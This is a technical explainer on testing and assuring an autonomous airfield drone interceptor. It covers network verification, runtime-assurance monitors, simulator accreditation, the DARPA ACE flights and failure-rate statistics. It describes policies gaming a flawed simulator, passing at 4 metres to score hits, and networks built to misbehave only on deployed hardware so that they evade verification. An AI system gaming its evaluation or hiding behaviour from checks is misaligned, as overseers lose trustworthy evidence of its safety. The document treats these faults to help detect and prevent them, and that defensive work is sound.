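Reading the reward's code would not reveal this fault, because the code calculates what its author intended. Reviewers could instead show experienced pilots pairs of recorded flights, ask which is better, and compare the answers with the reward's scores. The pilots would presumably prefer the aircraft that waited. This check takes an afternoon and can be done before training starts, but reviewers need the reward formula, so the contract should require the developer to provide it.

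### Proving what a network will do

The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems estimates that weather, terrain, other traffic and enemy actions could easily combine into billions or trillions of situations. Tests can sample only a few of them. Neural network verification covers a whole range of inputs at once. Engineers specify a set of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs, and a program tries to prove that every input in the first set gives an output in the second. If some input gives an unacceptable output, the program may find it.

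A network with one rectified unit, the `relu` function in the policy's code, is small enough to verify by hand. Let *x* be the distance to a helicopter in kilometres, from 0 to 1. The network calculates:

- h = relu(2x − 1)
- margin = x − h + 0.2

A positive margin means that "follow" scores higher than "intercept". The property to prove is that the margin is positive at every distance.

The quick method tracks only the lowest and highest possible values. Since *x* lies between 0 and 1, 2*x* − 1 lies between −1 and 1, and *h* between 0 and 1. The margin is therefore between 0 − 1 + 0.2 = −0.8 and 1 − 0 + 0.2 = 1.2, which doesn't rule out a negative margin. This range is too wide because the calculation combines values that can't occur together, such as *x* = 0 and *h* = 1.

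Splitting the problem at the point where the unit switches on settles it:

- If *x* is at most 0.5, then h = 0 and the margin is x + 0.2, which lies between 0.2 and 0.7.
- If *x* is at least 0.5, then h = 2x − 1 and the margin is 1.2 − x, which also lies between 0.2 and 0.7.

The margin is therefore positive at every distance from 0 to 1 kilometre, including all those that nobody would ever test.

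Each additional unit can double the number of cases, so the airfield policy's 256 units could produce about 10⁷⁷ cases, far too many to check one by one. Verification programs avoid most of them by calculating tighter ranges, which often show that a unit is always on or always off for the inputs in question. They split only the remaining units into on and off cases.

### The collision-avoidance networks

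Researchers developed many of these methods on ACAS Xu, a system that tells uncrewed aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers had calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. Engineers then trained 45 small neural networks, which together take up less than 3 megabytes, to imitate the table. Each network has 300 rectified linear units, takes five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice.

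Earlier certification work had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out bad advice in situations that fell between the simulated ones. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a verification program of the same name and used it to check ten properties of the system's networks. One property was that if the other aircraft is close and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. Another concerned a distant, slower aircraft. The program proved this second property for 41 of the 45 networks in about 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four.

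A third property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers later decided the behaviour was acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, and the property had not allowed for this. A violation can therefore mean that the requirement is wrong rather than the network, and someone who understands flying has to judge which.

Proving properties of single decisions does not prove that aircraft will avoid each other. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, started from positions where two aircraft had come within 500 feet and worked backwards, second by second, to see whether the networks' advice could have led there. They found that it could, even with perfect sensors, instant obedience and another aircraft that only flew straight. For the airfield aircraft, reviewers would also need to check whole engagements, because a series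 of individually reasonable choices could still lead into the helicopter lane.

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) reports that ACAS Xu relies on the certified tables in operation. The paper's method compresses these tables without changing any of the advice, and also makes properties easier to check. Where an exact method like this fits on the aircraft, there is little reason to accept a neural network's errors.

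Christensen and colleagues keep the network but add a small second table that corrects every entry it gets wrong. Their networks reproduce at least 97 per cent of a simplified collision-avoidance table, and with the corrections they give the right answer at every point in that table, though not necessarily between the points. This works because the original table already contained the right answers, and no such table exists for pictures of helicopters.

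### What current tools can handle

An annual competition measures progress. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe 25 sets of problems, on networks with anything from about 100 to 138 million trained numbers. The 2026 competition had 30 sets and 3,618 problems, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winning program's results included these:

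| Task of the networks | Trained numbers per network | Property | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu turn advice | 13,000 | Advice or scores stay acceptable throughout a region | 186 of 186 |
| Recognising indoor objects | 0.5 to 7.4 million | The label survives a tiny camera movement | 99 of 100 |
| Sorting small pictures into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The label survives slight changes to the pixels | 160 of 200 |
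| Sorting large photographs | 138 million | The label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |
| Recognising road signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | The label survives slight changes to the pixels | 36 of 45 |

Three programs settled every ACAS Xu problem within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 properties and finding 47 violations. That is a big improvement on 2017. For road signs, no program proved any property, and all 36 results were violations.

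The airfield policy is about the size of an ACAS Xu network, though it has 24 inputs instead of five. Reviewers could reasonably ask for a proof that "intercept" never gets the highest score when the label is "another aircraft", for every distance and speed in the operating conditions. The proof would not cover a broken sensor that returns "not a number", because that value lies outside any range of distances, so the conventional input check would still have to catch it.

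The camera network is much harder to verify. The proofs for the network with 138 million numbers show only that it gives particular photographs the same labels when particular pixels change slightly. In the indoor set, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. A helicopter that turns towards the camera at dusk changes nearly every pixel by a large amount, and no one knows how to write down the set of all such pictures.

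Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. In one group of networks that label small pictures in the 2026 competition, a network built to tolerate brightness changes of 2 steps on a 255-step scale labelled 84 per cent of pictures correctly, and a program could prove the result stable for 66 per cent. For a network built to tolerate 8 steps, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent.

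The verification programs also contain faults. In the 2026 competition, one leading program gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid example of the violation it reported, while the winner gave one. The program in second place gave none, although its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding tool. The competition doesn't yet require programs to produce proofs that a small independent checker could confirm, as can be done for ordinary code. Reviewers should therefore run at least two unrelated programs on any property that matters.

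A proof about exact arithmetic may also fail to hold for the processor on the aircraft, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order of the additions. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect such differences and misbehave only on the deployed machine. Every verification program they tested was vulnerable. An honest developer is unlikely to produce such a network by accident, but a hostile supplier might do it deliberately, which is another reason to care where the trained numbers came from.

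### Watching the policy in flight

If engineers can't prove that the policy always behaves well, they can put simpler code around it to prevent particular kinds of harm. This is runtime assurance, which the Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems describes as a deterministic "wrapper" with authority to intervene. To keep the airfield aircraft out of the helicopter lane, it could work like this:

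1. Ten times a second, a monitor reads the aircraft's position, speed and heading.
2. The monitor calculates where the aircraft could be at the next check if the policy stays in control, and whether there would still be room to turn away from the lane.
3. If there would be room, the policy keeps control. If not, the monitor switches control to a backup.
4. The backup, a short piece of conventional code, turns the aircraft steeply away and flies it to a holding point.
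5. The policy regains control only when the aircraft is well clear, so that the two don't swap control ten times a second.

Engineers have to prove that the trusted part meets two requirements. The backup must keep the aircraft out of the lane from any position where the monitor might hand over control, and the monitor must always hand over while the backup can still turn the aircraft away. If both are true and the aircraft starts in a safe position, each check guarantees that it can still escape at the next one. They must also show that the code does these calculations correctly and that no other software can overrule the switch.

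This proof doesn't use the policy's trained weights. Engineers can retrain the policy every week and the lane stays protected, as long as the aircraft's speed limits and handling don't change.

The US Air Force has applied the same idea to crewed aircraft since 2014, when it began fitting F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. The untrusted controller is the pilot, who can pass out in a hard turn. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the ground. If the aircraft is about to lose its last chance to climb clear, the system rolls it upright, pulls up and then returns control. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness over Arizona. The system intervenes as late as it safely can, because pilots would switch it off if it kept taking control unnecessarily.

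### How far from the lane to turn

A geofence is a boundary on a map that the aircraft must not cross. The monitor needs to know how much room a turn takes. For an aircraft flying straight at the fence:

distance = v × t + v² ÷ a + e

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the turn begins, *a* the sideways acceleration in the turn and *e* the possible error in position. The aircraft's invented figures are:

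- **Delay:** the position reading may be 0.1 seconds old, the next check may be 0.1 seconds away, and the control surfaces need 0.2 seconds. At 50 metres a second, the aircraft covers 50 × 0.4 = 20 metres.
- **Turn:** at 20 metres per second squared, about twice the acceleration of gravity, the radius is 50² ÷ 20 = 125 metres. The aircraft gets that much closer to the fence before it is flying parallel to it.
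- **Position error:** 10 metres.

The total is 155 metres. A ground vehicle braking in a straight line at the same rate would need only half the 125 metres, because its stopping distance is v² ÷ 2a.

At 60 metres a second the total rises to 214 metres, since the turning term grows with the square of the speed. A tailwind of 12 metres a second, the limit in the concept, adds about 55 metres to the original figure, because it pushes the aircraft towards the fence during the turn. A monitor that always switched at 155 metres would therefore switch too late in that wind. It has to use the current speed and wind, or assume the worst case for both.

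Assuming the worst weakens the defence, because an interceptor heading for the lane would have to turn back several hundred metres short of it, and an enemy who worked this out could send drones along the lane. The base could let the operator open the lane to interceptors when no helicopter is due, but the operator's flight schedule would then become part of the safety case.

### Where runtime assurance fails

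The monitor depends on correct sensing. If jamming shifts the aircraft's satellite position reading by 300 metres, the monitor may calculate that the lane is a safe distance away while the aircraft is already inside it. The proof would still be valid, but its assumption of a 10-metre error would be false. Engineers could compare the satellite reading with the ground radar's and make the aircraft break off if the two differ by more than 30 metres.

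The Department of Defense's guidebook also warns that defining the safety boundary can be a significant challenge. The boundary is easy to define for one aircraft and one fence. When twelve interceptors fly at once, the space in which each can fly safely depends on the positions and speeds of the other eleven, and turning away from the lane may cause a collision with another aircraft.

The guidebook suggests that machine learning could help detect anomalies. That is useful for alerting testers, but a learned monitor allowed to take control would itself need all the evidence that runtime assurance was meant to make unnecessary.

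No simple boundary can rule out the worst accident at the airfield, an attack on a helicopter that the camera network has labelled as a drone. Trusted code can calculate the distance to a fence, but to detect a wrong label, a monitor would have to recognise helicopters better than the camera network does, in which case engineers would use it in place of that network. If the width limit and the transponder check also miss the error, the monitor would let the attack go ahead, because the aircraft's position, speed and distance from the lane would all be within limits.

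## Building a simulation and showing that it can be trusted

Testers have to put the whole system through thousands of situations to measure how often the airfield aircraft would mistake a helicopter for a drone. They will do nearly all of this in a simulator, so someone has to check the simulator against the real aircraft first.

### Why so much testing happens in simulation

Live trials of this aircraft are expensive because every success destroys it along with its target. Suppose testers want to fly it against the six listed drone types in four raid sizes, four levels of light, four wind strengths, three levels of visibility and five kinds of jamming. That makes 5,760 combinations. At an invented price of $60,000 a trial, flying each combination once would cost about $346 million, and at four trials a day it would take nearly four years.

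Some live trials are too dangerous to run, such as letting the aircraft decide whether to ram a helicopter with a crew. An enemy who watches a live jamming trial may learn which kind of jamming works. Testers may also have no example of the enemy's newest drone. The Department of Defense manual *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) accepts simulation where real threats are unavailable, or where scale, safety or another defensible constraint rules out a live test.

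Simulation matters even more for learned policies because engineers train them in it as well as test them. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) notes that data from real aircraft are scarce, costly and often classified, and that what a policy learns transfers better to a real aircraft if the simulated aircraft, sensors and weapons are close to the real ones. An error in the simulator can therefore teach a policy the wrong behavior and then make that behavior score well in testing. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems treats simulation as a complement to live testing and warns against relying on it too much.

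### From intended use to accreditation

The Department of Defense instruction *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) defines the terms and sets the minimum records for simulations that support the department's decisions. The manual adds procedures for simulations that replace live data in operational tests and in live-fire tests, which examine how well weapons destroy targets and survive hits.

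The work starts with a statement of intended use, which under the instruction covers the type of problem, how people will run the simulation and what it will produce. For the airfield aircraft, the statement might be: "Estimate the share of single drones, of the six listed types, that version 12 of the software destroys before they come within 300 metres of a building, in daylight and in winds of up to 12 metres a second." A statement such as "support testing of the interceptor" would be too vague for anyone to work out how accurate the simulated wind has to be.

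Under the manual, testers also set the acceptance criteria at the beginning, including how much uncertainty they will tolerate. If the criteria were set later, a team that had already measured a 3-metre error would find it easy to decide that 4 metres is acceptable.

The next step is to write a conceptual model, which describes what the simulator will include, simplify and leave out. It might specify gusty wind, a radar error of 5 metres, drones that fly straight or weave, and no other air traffic. People who know the subject should read it before programmers start work. A pilot, for example, would notice that it omits helicopters. The instruction makes the Defense Intelligence Agency the final judge of whether simulated foreign forces are accurate. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency is responsible for the terrain.

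Engineers then verify the code by checking that the program matches the conceptual model. They can compare its results with hand calculations. For example, an object dropped from 100 metres without air resistance should land after 4.5 seconds. They should also shorten the time step and see whether the results change. If the simulator updates positions ten times a second while the aircraft and drone approach each other at 100 metres a second, the gap between them changes by 10 metres at each update. A program that checks for contact only at those updates will miss many collisions. With 1,000 updates a second, the gap changes by 10 centimetres at a time.

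Validation compares the simulator with the real world. The plan names the quantities to compare, the conditions that testers will vary, and any conditions they won't vary that could still affect the result. The manual forbids validating a simulation with the data that engineers used to create, fit or train it. A team with 60 recorded flights might use 40 to adjust the simulated drag and validate the simulator with the other 20. If the team used all 60 to adjust the drag, the simulator could reproduce those flights closely and still be wrong about the next one.

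The validation report has to estimate two kinds of uncertainty. Statistical uncertainty comes from chance, such as a gust of wind, and shrinks as testers add runs. Systematic uncertainty comes from a constant error and doesn't shrink. If the simulated drag is 5 per cent too low, it will be too low in all 10,000 runs, and the large number of runs will make the wrong answer look precise.

Finally, an official decides whether to accredit the simulation for the stated use. For operational tests, the service's operational test agency makes this decision. Under the manual, the agency can't accredit a simulation until verification and validation are complete for the relevant conditions. If the team flew only in winds of up to 8 metres a second, the agency might accept an argument from physics that the flight model also holds at 12. No physical law predicts how much worse the camera network gets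 at dusk, so daylight flights can't support a claim about dusk. Accreditation is also limited to the stated use, so a simulation accredited for estimating the share of drones stopped isn't accredited for estimating how often the aircraft attacks helicopters.

The manual leaves the tolerance to each accreditation plan. For programmes on the Pentagon's oversight list, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reviews the plans and reports, and can waive the rule that accreditation must come before the runs whose results count. A small interceptor may not be on that list, in which case the same agency would plan the runs and accredit the simulator, and the Director would not check whether the tolerance was too generous.

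### Adding real parts

Testers can replace parts of the simulation with real ones as the system matures:

| Type of test | What is real | What is simulated | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software-only | The policy, camera network and flight code | The aircraft, its sensors and the outside world | Bad choices across thousands of engagements |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Also the onboard computers, radio and control motors | Flight, weather and drones | Late messages or an overloaded processor |
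| Live-virtual-constructive | Also the aircraft in flight and its operator | Drones and other traffic | The effects of real wind, vibration and human reactions |

In the last type, "live" means real people with real equipment, "virtual" means real people operating simulated equipment, and "constructive" means both are simulated. The airfield aircraft could fly over an empty range while a pilot on the ground flies a simulated helicopter and a computer controls simulated drones. Engineers feed the positions of the helicopter and drones into the aircraft's radar input, so if the aircraft attacks the helicopter, it dives at a point where nothing is there to hit.

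This would test the policy and the call-off button well but the camera network poorly, because the camera would record only sky. Engineers would have to insert a drawn helicopter into the picture, and the network may recognise a drawn helicopter more or less easily than a real one. They should also fly a real helicopter at a safe distance and record how the network labels it.

The guidebook recommends running the aircraft's actual software in the simulation where practical. This can limit simulation speed, since some decision software works properly only in real time. On one hardware bench, 10,000 engagements of 30 seconds take 83 hours. A hundred computers, each running software-only tests at 100 times normal speed, finish the same number in 30 seconds. The sensible arrangement is to run most engagements in software and repeat a sample on the bench, including all those where timing could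 matter.

Testers can also run the software on a stand-in aircraft. The guidebook suggests starting with simulated physics, then moving to a small drone and then to a modified fighter, but warns that results from a stand-in may not hold for the final aircraft.

### Comparing simulated and flown paths

Suppose the team flies its 20 held-back engagements against simulated drones, so that nothing gets destroyed. It records the wind and the starting positions, then runs the same 20 engagements entirely in software. A simple measure of the discrepancy between two paths is the root-mean-square gap:

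D = √((g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²) ÷ n)

Each *g* is the distance between the simulated and flown positions at the same moment. If the distances at five moments are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6 metres, their squares add up to 50, the mean of the squares is 10, and D is √10, or about 3.2 metres.

Whether an error of 3.2 metres is acceptable depends on how the simulator will be used. To test whether the aircraft stays out of the helicopter lane, engineers could widen the simulated lane by 10 metres, because the largest error was 6 metres. The same simulator is nearly useless for predicting hits if the aircraft has to pass within 1.5 metres of a drone's centre and the 6-metre error comes at the end of the chase.

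The team should compare the simulation with the recorded flight in two ways. The first is to replay the recorded commands in the simulation, which tests only the flight model. The second is to let the policy choose again, which tests the flight model and the policy together. In this second test, a difference of half a metre may switch the policy from "follow" to "intercept", after which the simulated and real paths separate completely. A large discrepancy may therefore have little to do with aerodynamics, and the team would learn more by counting how often the policy's choices differ from those it made in flight.

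The average miss distance is a tempting measure because it reduces everything to one number. With 100 engagements of each kind, it could give this result:

| | Simulated | Flown |
|---|---|---|
| Close passes | 100 at 1.0 metre | 95 at 0.7 metres |
| Wide passes | None | 5 at 6.7 metres |
| Average miss distance | 1.0 metre | 1.0 metre |
| Hits (within 1.5 metres) | 100 | 95 |

The averages agree exactly, but the simulator predicted none of the failures. The guidebook advises also comparing the spread of results, which would reveal the problem because the standard deviation is zero in the simulator and 1.3 metres in flight. Comparing the share of passes wider than 1.5 metres is more direct, because the drone gets through on those passes. If the simulator overestimated the success rate by five percentage points, an aircraft that stops only 87 drones in 100 would appear to meet the concept's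 requirement of 90.

The team would then examine what the five wide passes had in common. If the drone turned hard in the last second each time, the simulator may be accurate for drones that fly straight and wrong for drones that turn, and the enemy can choose which to send. If 5 per cent of flights end in a wide pass, a test of only 20 flights has a 36 per cent chance of including none. The plan should therefore deliberately include drones that turn.

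### Sources of the simulation-to-reality gap

The difference between a policy's behaviour in the simulator and in the world can come from any part of the model:

| Source | What the simulator may assume | What may happen at the airfield |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Sharp pictures and small, random radar errors | Rain on the lens, glare from a low sun, blur from vibration |
| Aerodynamics | A new, clean aircraft | A dented wing, ice, or a battery that is weak in the cold |
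| Delays | Every reading is current | The radar reading is 0.1 seconds old |
| Communications | Occasional lost messages | Jamming that blocks every message for ten seconds |
| Operator | Someone who always reacts in two seconds | Someone watching another drone, or tired of false alarms |
| Adversary | Drones that follow known routes | Drones that change route after the first losses |

Small errors can matter a great deal. A drone crossing the aircraft's path at 20 metres a second moves 2 metres in 0.1 seconds, so an aircraft that aims at the drone's last reported position will miss. The manual warns that combining accredited models may also give wrong results if they make different assumptions about inputs and outputs. For example, one might measure height from sea level and another from the ground.

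The guidebook recommends starting with simple models and refining them as the question requires. Adding detail everywhere is slow and often pointless. If changing the simulated drag by 10 per cent does not change the share of drones stopped, engineers can spend their time on modelling the camera instead.

The adversary is the hardest part to validate because the enemy will change tactics in response to an interceptor, whereas drag stays the same and engineers can measure it in a wind tunnel. Recordings of past raids only show how drones flew against guns and jammers. After losing a few drones to the airfield aircraft, the enemy might send them up the helicopter lane, attack at dusk or use cheap decoys. Intelligence analysts can check a simulated drone's speed and size against captured examples, but they have no data on tactics that nobody has used yet. The accreditation should list the tactics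 it covers. Mixed tests, in which people fly the simulated drones and try to get through, would uncover some of the others.

### Training on many versions of the simulator

Engineers can't remove every error from a simulator, so they often use domain randomisation, training the policy on many slightly different simulators. Before each engagement, the program might draw a drag between 80 and 120 per cent of the estimate and a delay between 0.05 and 0.25 seconds. The policy then can't rely on one exact value, and the real aircraft's drag and delay will, with luck, fall within the ranges. The guidebook recommends the same method for testing, randomly varying the weather, light, terrain, sensor noise and limits of the controls. It notes that experts have to choose realistic ranges because careless choices can bias the results.

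Wide randomisation ranges can reduce performance. A policy that must cope with a delay of 0.25 seconds may attack more cautiously than one trained for the true delay of 0.1 seconds, and so stop fewer drones. It is better to measure the delay and narrow the range than to rely on randomisation instead.

Randomising values such as drag also can't add a helicopter that the simulator lacks, or correct a reward that favours crossing the landing lane. It can also make dangerous combinations far too rare, because programs often draw each value separately. If five conditions are drawn independently, all five fall in their worst tenth in only 1 engagement in 100,000. At the airfield, however, a single jammer could degrade the satellite position, the radio and the radar link together on every night of a serious attack.

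### Policies that exploit the simulator

Training favours whatever scores well in the simulator, including behaviour that works only because of a mistake in the simulator's code. Suppose a programmer saves computing time by counting any pass within 5 metres of a drone as a collision. Training may then produce a policy of passing at 4 metres, because that allows faster flight and less turning. This policy would stop nearly every drone in the simulator but almost none over the airfield.

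Validation can miss this fault. The engineers may have compared the simulator with flights by an older policy that rarely passed at 4 metres, and found good agreement. Training then steers the new policy into the conditions where the simulator is wrong. Reviewers should therefore check the simulator in the situations the trained policy reaches, and check again after retraining, even if the simulator hasn't changed.

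Testing the policy in the simulator that trained it won't reveal the fault either, because the score depends on the same 5-metre rule. The guidebook recommends independent, government-owned simulations to keep evaluation separate from the developer's goals. Another advantage is that they probably contain different mistakes. If a policy stops 97 per cent of drones in the developer's simulator but 60 per cent in the government's, someone should watch the recordings to find out why. The comparison is less useful if both teams built on the same open-source flight model.

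### The 2020 dogfights

DARPA began the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019 to develop trusted AI for air combat. ACE is a useful real example because its policies moved from a simulator to a full-size fighter in public view.

In August 2020, eight teams entered policies in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between simulated F-16 fighters. The winning policy, from a small company called Heron Systems, also beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the simulator and the second-place policy, which beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0.

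The simulator modelled flight in detail and accepted control inputs 50 times a second. Its treatment of information was much less realistic. Each policy received the opponent's position, speed and attitude without any sensor noise. The gun was also simplified. An aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone ahead of its nose, at a distance *d* of between 500 and 3,000 feet:

damage per second = (3,000 − d) ÷ 2,500

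Damage was 1 per second at a range of 500 feet and half that at 1,750 feet. The simulation did not model bullets, so a policy did not have to allow for their travel time. An aircraft also lost if it dropped below an altitude of 1,000 feet, so a policy could win by drawing its opponent below that limit.

Aviation Week's *DARPA* reported that perfect information let the winning policy exploit its very precise control. The policy also flew head-on at its opponent in passes that would have broken the rules for real training flights, according to Sandboxx's *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT*. Its developers had not yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe (The Washington Times, 2024). The organisers' rules for the contest allowed all of this. The 5–0 score shows how the policy performed in that game, but it is only weak evidence about a fight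 in which each side has to find the other with imperfect sensors.

### The X-62A flights

In December 2022, four organisations flew their AI agents on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. The opponents and weapons were simulated, and a safety pilot could take control. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", without giving figures. The programme had planned to fly smaller aircraft first, and skipping that stage saved a year or more.

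The team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, ending with flights against a real F-16 (DefenseScoop (2024)). Over those flights, it changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software (Kohler (2024), *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. The safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights.

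The changes average about 4,800 lines a flight, which would take one reviewer 32 hours to read at 150 lines an hour. Aerospace America reported in 2024 that engineers often made the changes overnight and loaded them while the aircraft was taxiing or already flying. That pace was reasonable for an experiment with safety pilots aboard. The airfield aircraft has nobody in the cockpit, so its engineers would need to rely much more on the simulator and on a protected flight computer.

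The most specific public account of a difference comes from Shield AI, one of the developers. Its *Autonomy for the World* reports that the policy closed in too aggressively for a gun shot. The test pilots suggested a limit on closing speed that depended on distance, engineers added it to the training, and the company says precision and safety improved at once. The fault was probably at least partly in what the training rewarded, so a better model of the aircraft alone might not have fixed it.

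Shield AI also set targets for the policy to meet before live flight: a kill rate above 90 per cent when it started on the attack, and a death rate below 10 per cent when it started on the defensive. These figures measure how well a policy fights, and a policy could reach them in an inaccurate simulator. Outsiders would need comparable flight results to judge the simulator, but in 2024 DARPA and the Air Force were not disclosing how often the AI won.

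### Results from 2025 and 2026

The Air Force's Have Remy project tested domain randomisation more directly. In 2025, Lockheed Martin and students at the Air Force's test pilot school trained policies to dodge missiles in simplified, randomised simulations, according to Aerospace America. They started with dozens of policies, moved the best through medium- and high-fidelity simulators, and chose at least five for half a dozen real flights on the X-62A against simulated missiles. BoltFlight's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests* reports more than 100 live test points. Engineers used lessons from the flights to improve the software, and could develop and test an update in hours (The Aviationist (2026)).

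Participants agreed that the method had transferred the policies' skills to real flight. The flights make that plausible, but the participants were judging a method they had used themselves, and they don't appear to have published a measure of the discrepancy between simulation and flight or a tolerance for it. In one flight, the policy turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats. A reviewer would want to replay that scenario in the simulator to see whether the simulated aircraft did the same thing, in which case only the pilots' expectations were wrong, or whether the simulator failed to match the real flight.

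Later flights replaced some of the idealised information with live sensor data, which has errors and gaps that the 2020 contest left out. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that in April 2026, policies on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a target in the air. A radar is due to follow.

In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was controlling a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, with a pilot aboard who can switch it off. The new aircraft will support Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, a successor to ACE that focuses on combat between groups of aircraft beyond visual range. Evidence that a simulator matches the X-62A won't automatically apply to these aircraft. Long-range combat also depends more than a dogfight on sensors, communications and the enemy's decisions, which are harder to validate than the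 way an F-16 turns. Research on group combat has further to go too. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* points out that most reinforcement learning for combat beyond visual range still pits one aircraft against one.

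## Measuring how well a policy performs in simulation

Once an agency has accredited a simulator for a stated use, testers can measure how often the airfield aircraft stops a drone and how often it attacks something else. They work in this order:

1. Define success and failure.
2. Describe the conditions the aircraft will meet and how common each one is.
3. Choose scenarios from that description.
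4. Run them with the software that the service intends to field.
5. Estimate the success and failure rates.
6. Report each rate and its uncertainty, condition by condition.

### Defining success and failure

Under the concept, the aircraft succeeds if it destroys a drone before it comes within 300 metres of a building, and fails if it attacks anything other than the six listed types. Testers have to settle smaller questions before they see any results. For example, the policy might choose "intercept" against a light aircraft and switch to "break off" two seconds later. Testers could sensibly count these cases separately as near misses. They also need a rule for runs in which the simulator crashes. If it crashes mostly when twelve aircraft crowd together, discarding those runs makes the aircraft look better than it is.

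The error rate also depends on what reviewers count. At ten choices a second, the policy makes 300 choices in a 30-second engagement. If one of them sends the aircraft into a helicopter, the error rate is 0.3 per cent of choices but 100 per cent of engagements. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends that each measure keep its own units and denominator. A combined score that added points for drones destroyed and subtracted points for helicopters hit could still be high after a helicopter crew was killed, if the policy destroyed enough drones.

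The survey also points out that changing how often a policy makes decisions changes the system under test. If testers cut the rate to five decisions a second to save computing time, they would no longer be measuring how the original aircraft performs.

### What a test without failures supports

Suppose the aircraft makes a wrong attack in a share *p* of encounters. One simulated encounter passes without a wrong attack with probability 1 − p, and *n* independent encounters all do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out any value of *p* that would produce such a clean test less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value they can't rule out is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is:

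p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large *n* this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Runs, all without failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

Thirty live trials would cost $1.8 million at the invented price of $60,000 each, and could still miss a fault that affects nearly 1 encounter in 10. Showing that the policy meets the concept's limit of 1 wrong attack in 10,000 encounters requires 29,956 runs without a wrong attack, which only a simulator can provide.

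The formula also quantifies the lawyers' doubts about the flying club. The aircraft made no errors in 6,000 simulated daylight passes seen from the side, so its error rate on such passes could still be as high as 0.05 per cent. At that rate, eight such passes a day would lead to one wrong attack every 250 days on average.

The runs have to be independent. If testers generate 30,000 runs by slightly varying 50 recorded helicopter flights, they learn only about those 50 flights, and a helicopter that flies differently may still confuse the camera network. *Physical AI* notes that real trials can also be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator.

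If the test produces *k* failures, the upper limit is the value of *p* at which *k* or fewer failures would occur 5 per cent of the time:

C(n,0)(1 − p)ⁿ + C(n,1)p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ + … + C(n,k)pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, show that this limit holds for any robot and any policy, however complicated, as long as the runs are independent and the simulator is accurate. One failure raises the limit from about 3/n to 4.7/n, two raise it to 6.3/n, and ten raise it to 17/n. A team that sees one wrong attack therefore needs about 47,400 runs to support the same claim as 29,956 runs with no failures.

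The same arithmetic applies to success rates. To show that the aircraft stops at least 90 drones in 100, a team could fly 29 trials and require success in all of them. But an aircraft that really stops 95 in 100 would pass only 23 per cent of the time. A short test strict enough to screen out bad aircraft will usually reject good ones too, so the plan should allow for more trials and a few failures.

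Testers should fix the number of runs in advance. If they check the result after every 1,000 runs and stop as soon as it looks good, they are more likely to get a good result by chance. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) points out that these repeated checks invalidate ordinary confidence intervals, and it constructs intervals that stay valid however often testers check.

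### Choosing scenarios and weighting the results

The simplest way to choose scenarios is to draw them at random in the proportions expected at the base. Common conditions then get most of the runs, and rare ones get too few to measure. In stratified sampling, testers instead divide the conditions into groups, run enough scenarios in each group, and weight the results by how common each group is. For single drones, they might find:

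| Condition | Expected share of raids | Runs | Drones that got through | Rate, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, no jamming | 60% | 1,000 | 20 | 2% (1.3–3.1%) |
| Low light, no jamming | 20% | 1,000 | 60 | 6% (4.7–7.6%) |
| Daylight, jamming | 12% | 1,000 | 80 | 8% (6.5–9.8%) |
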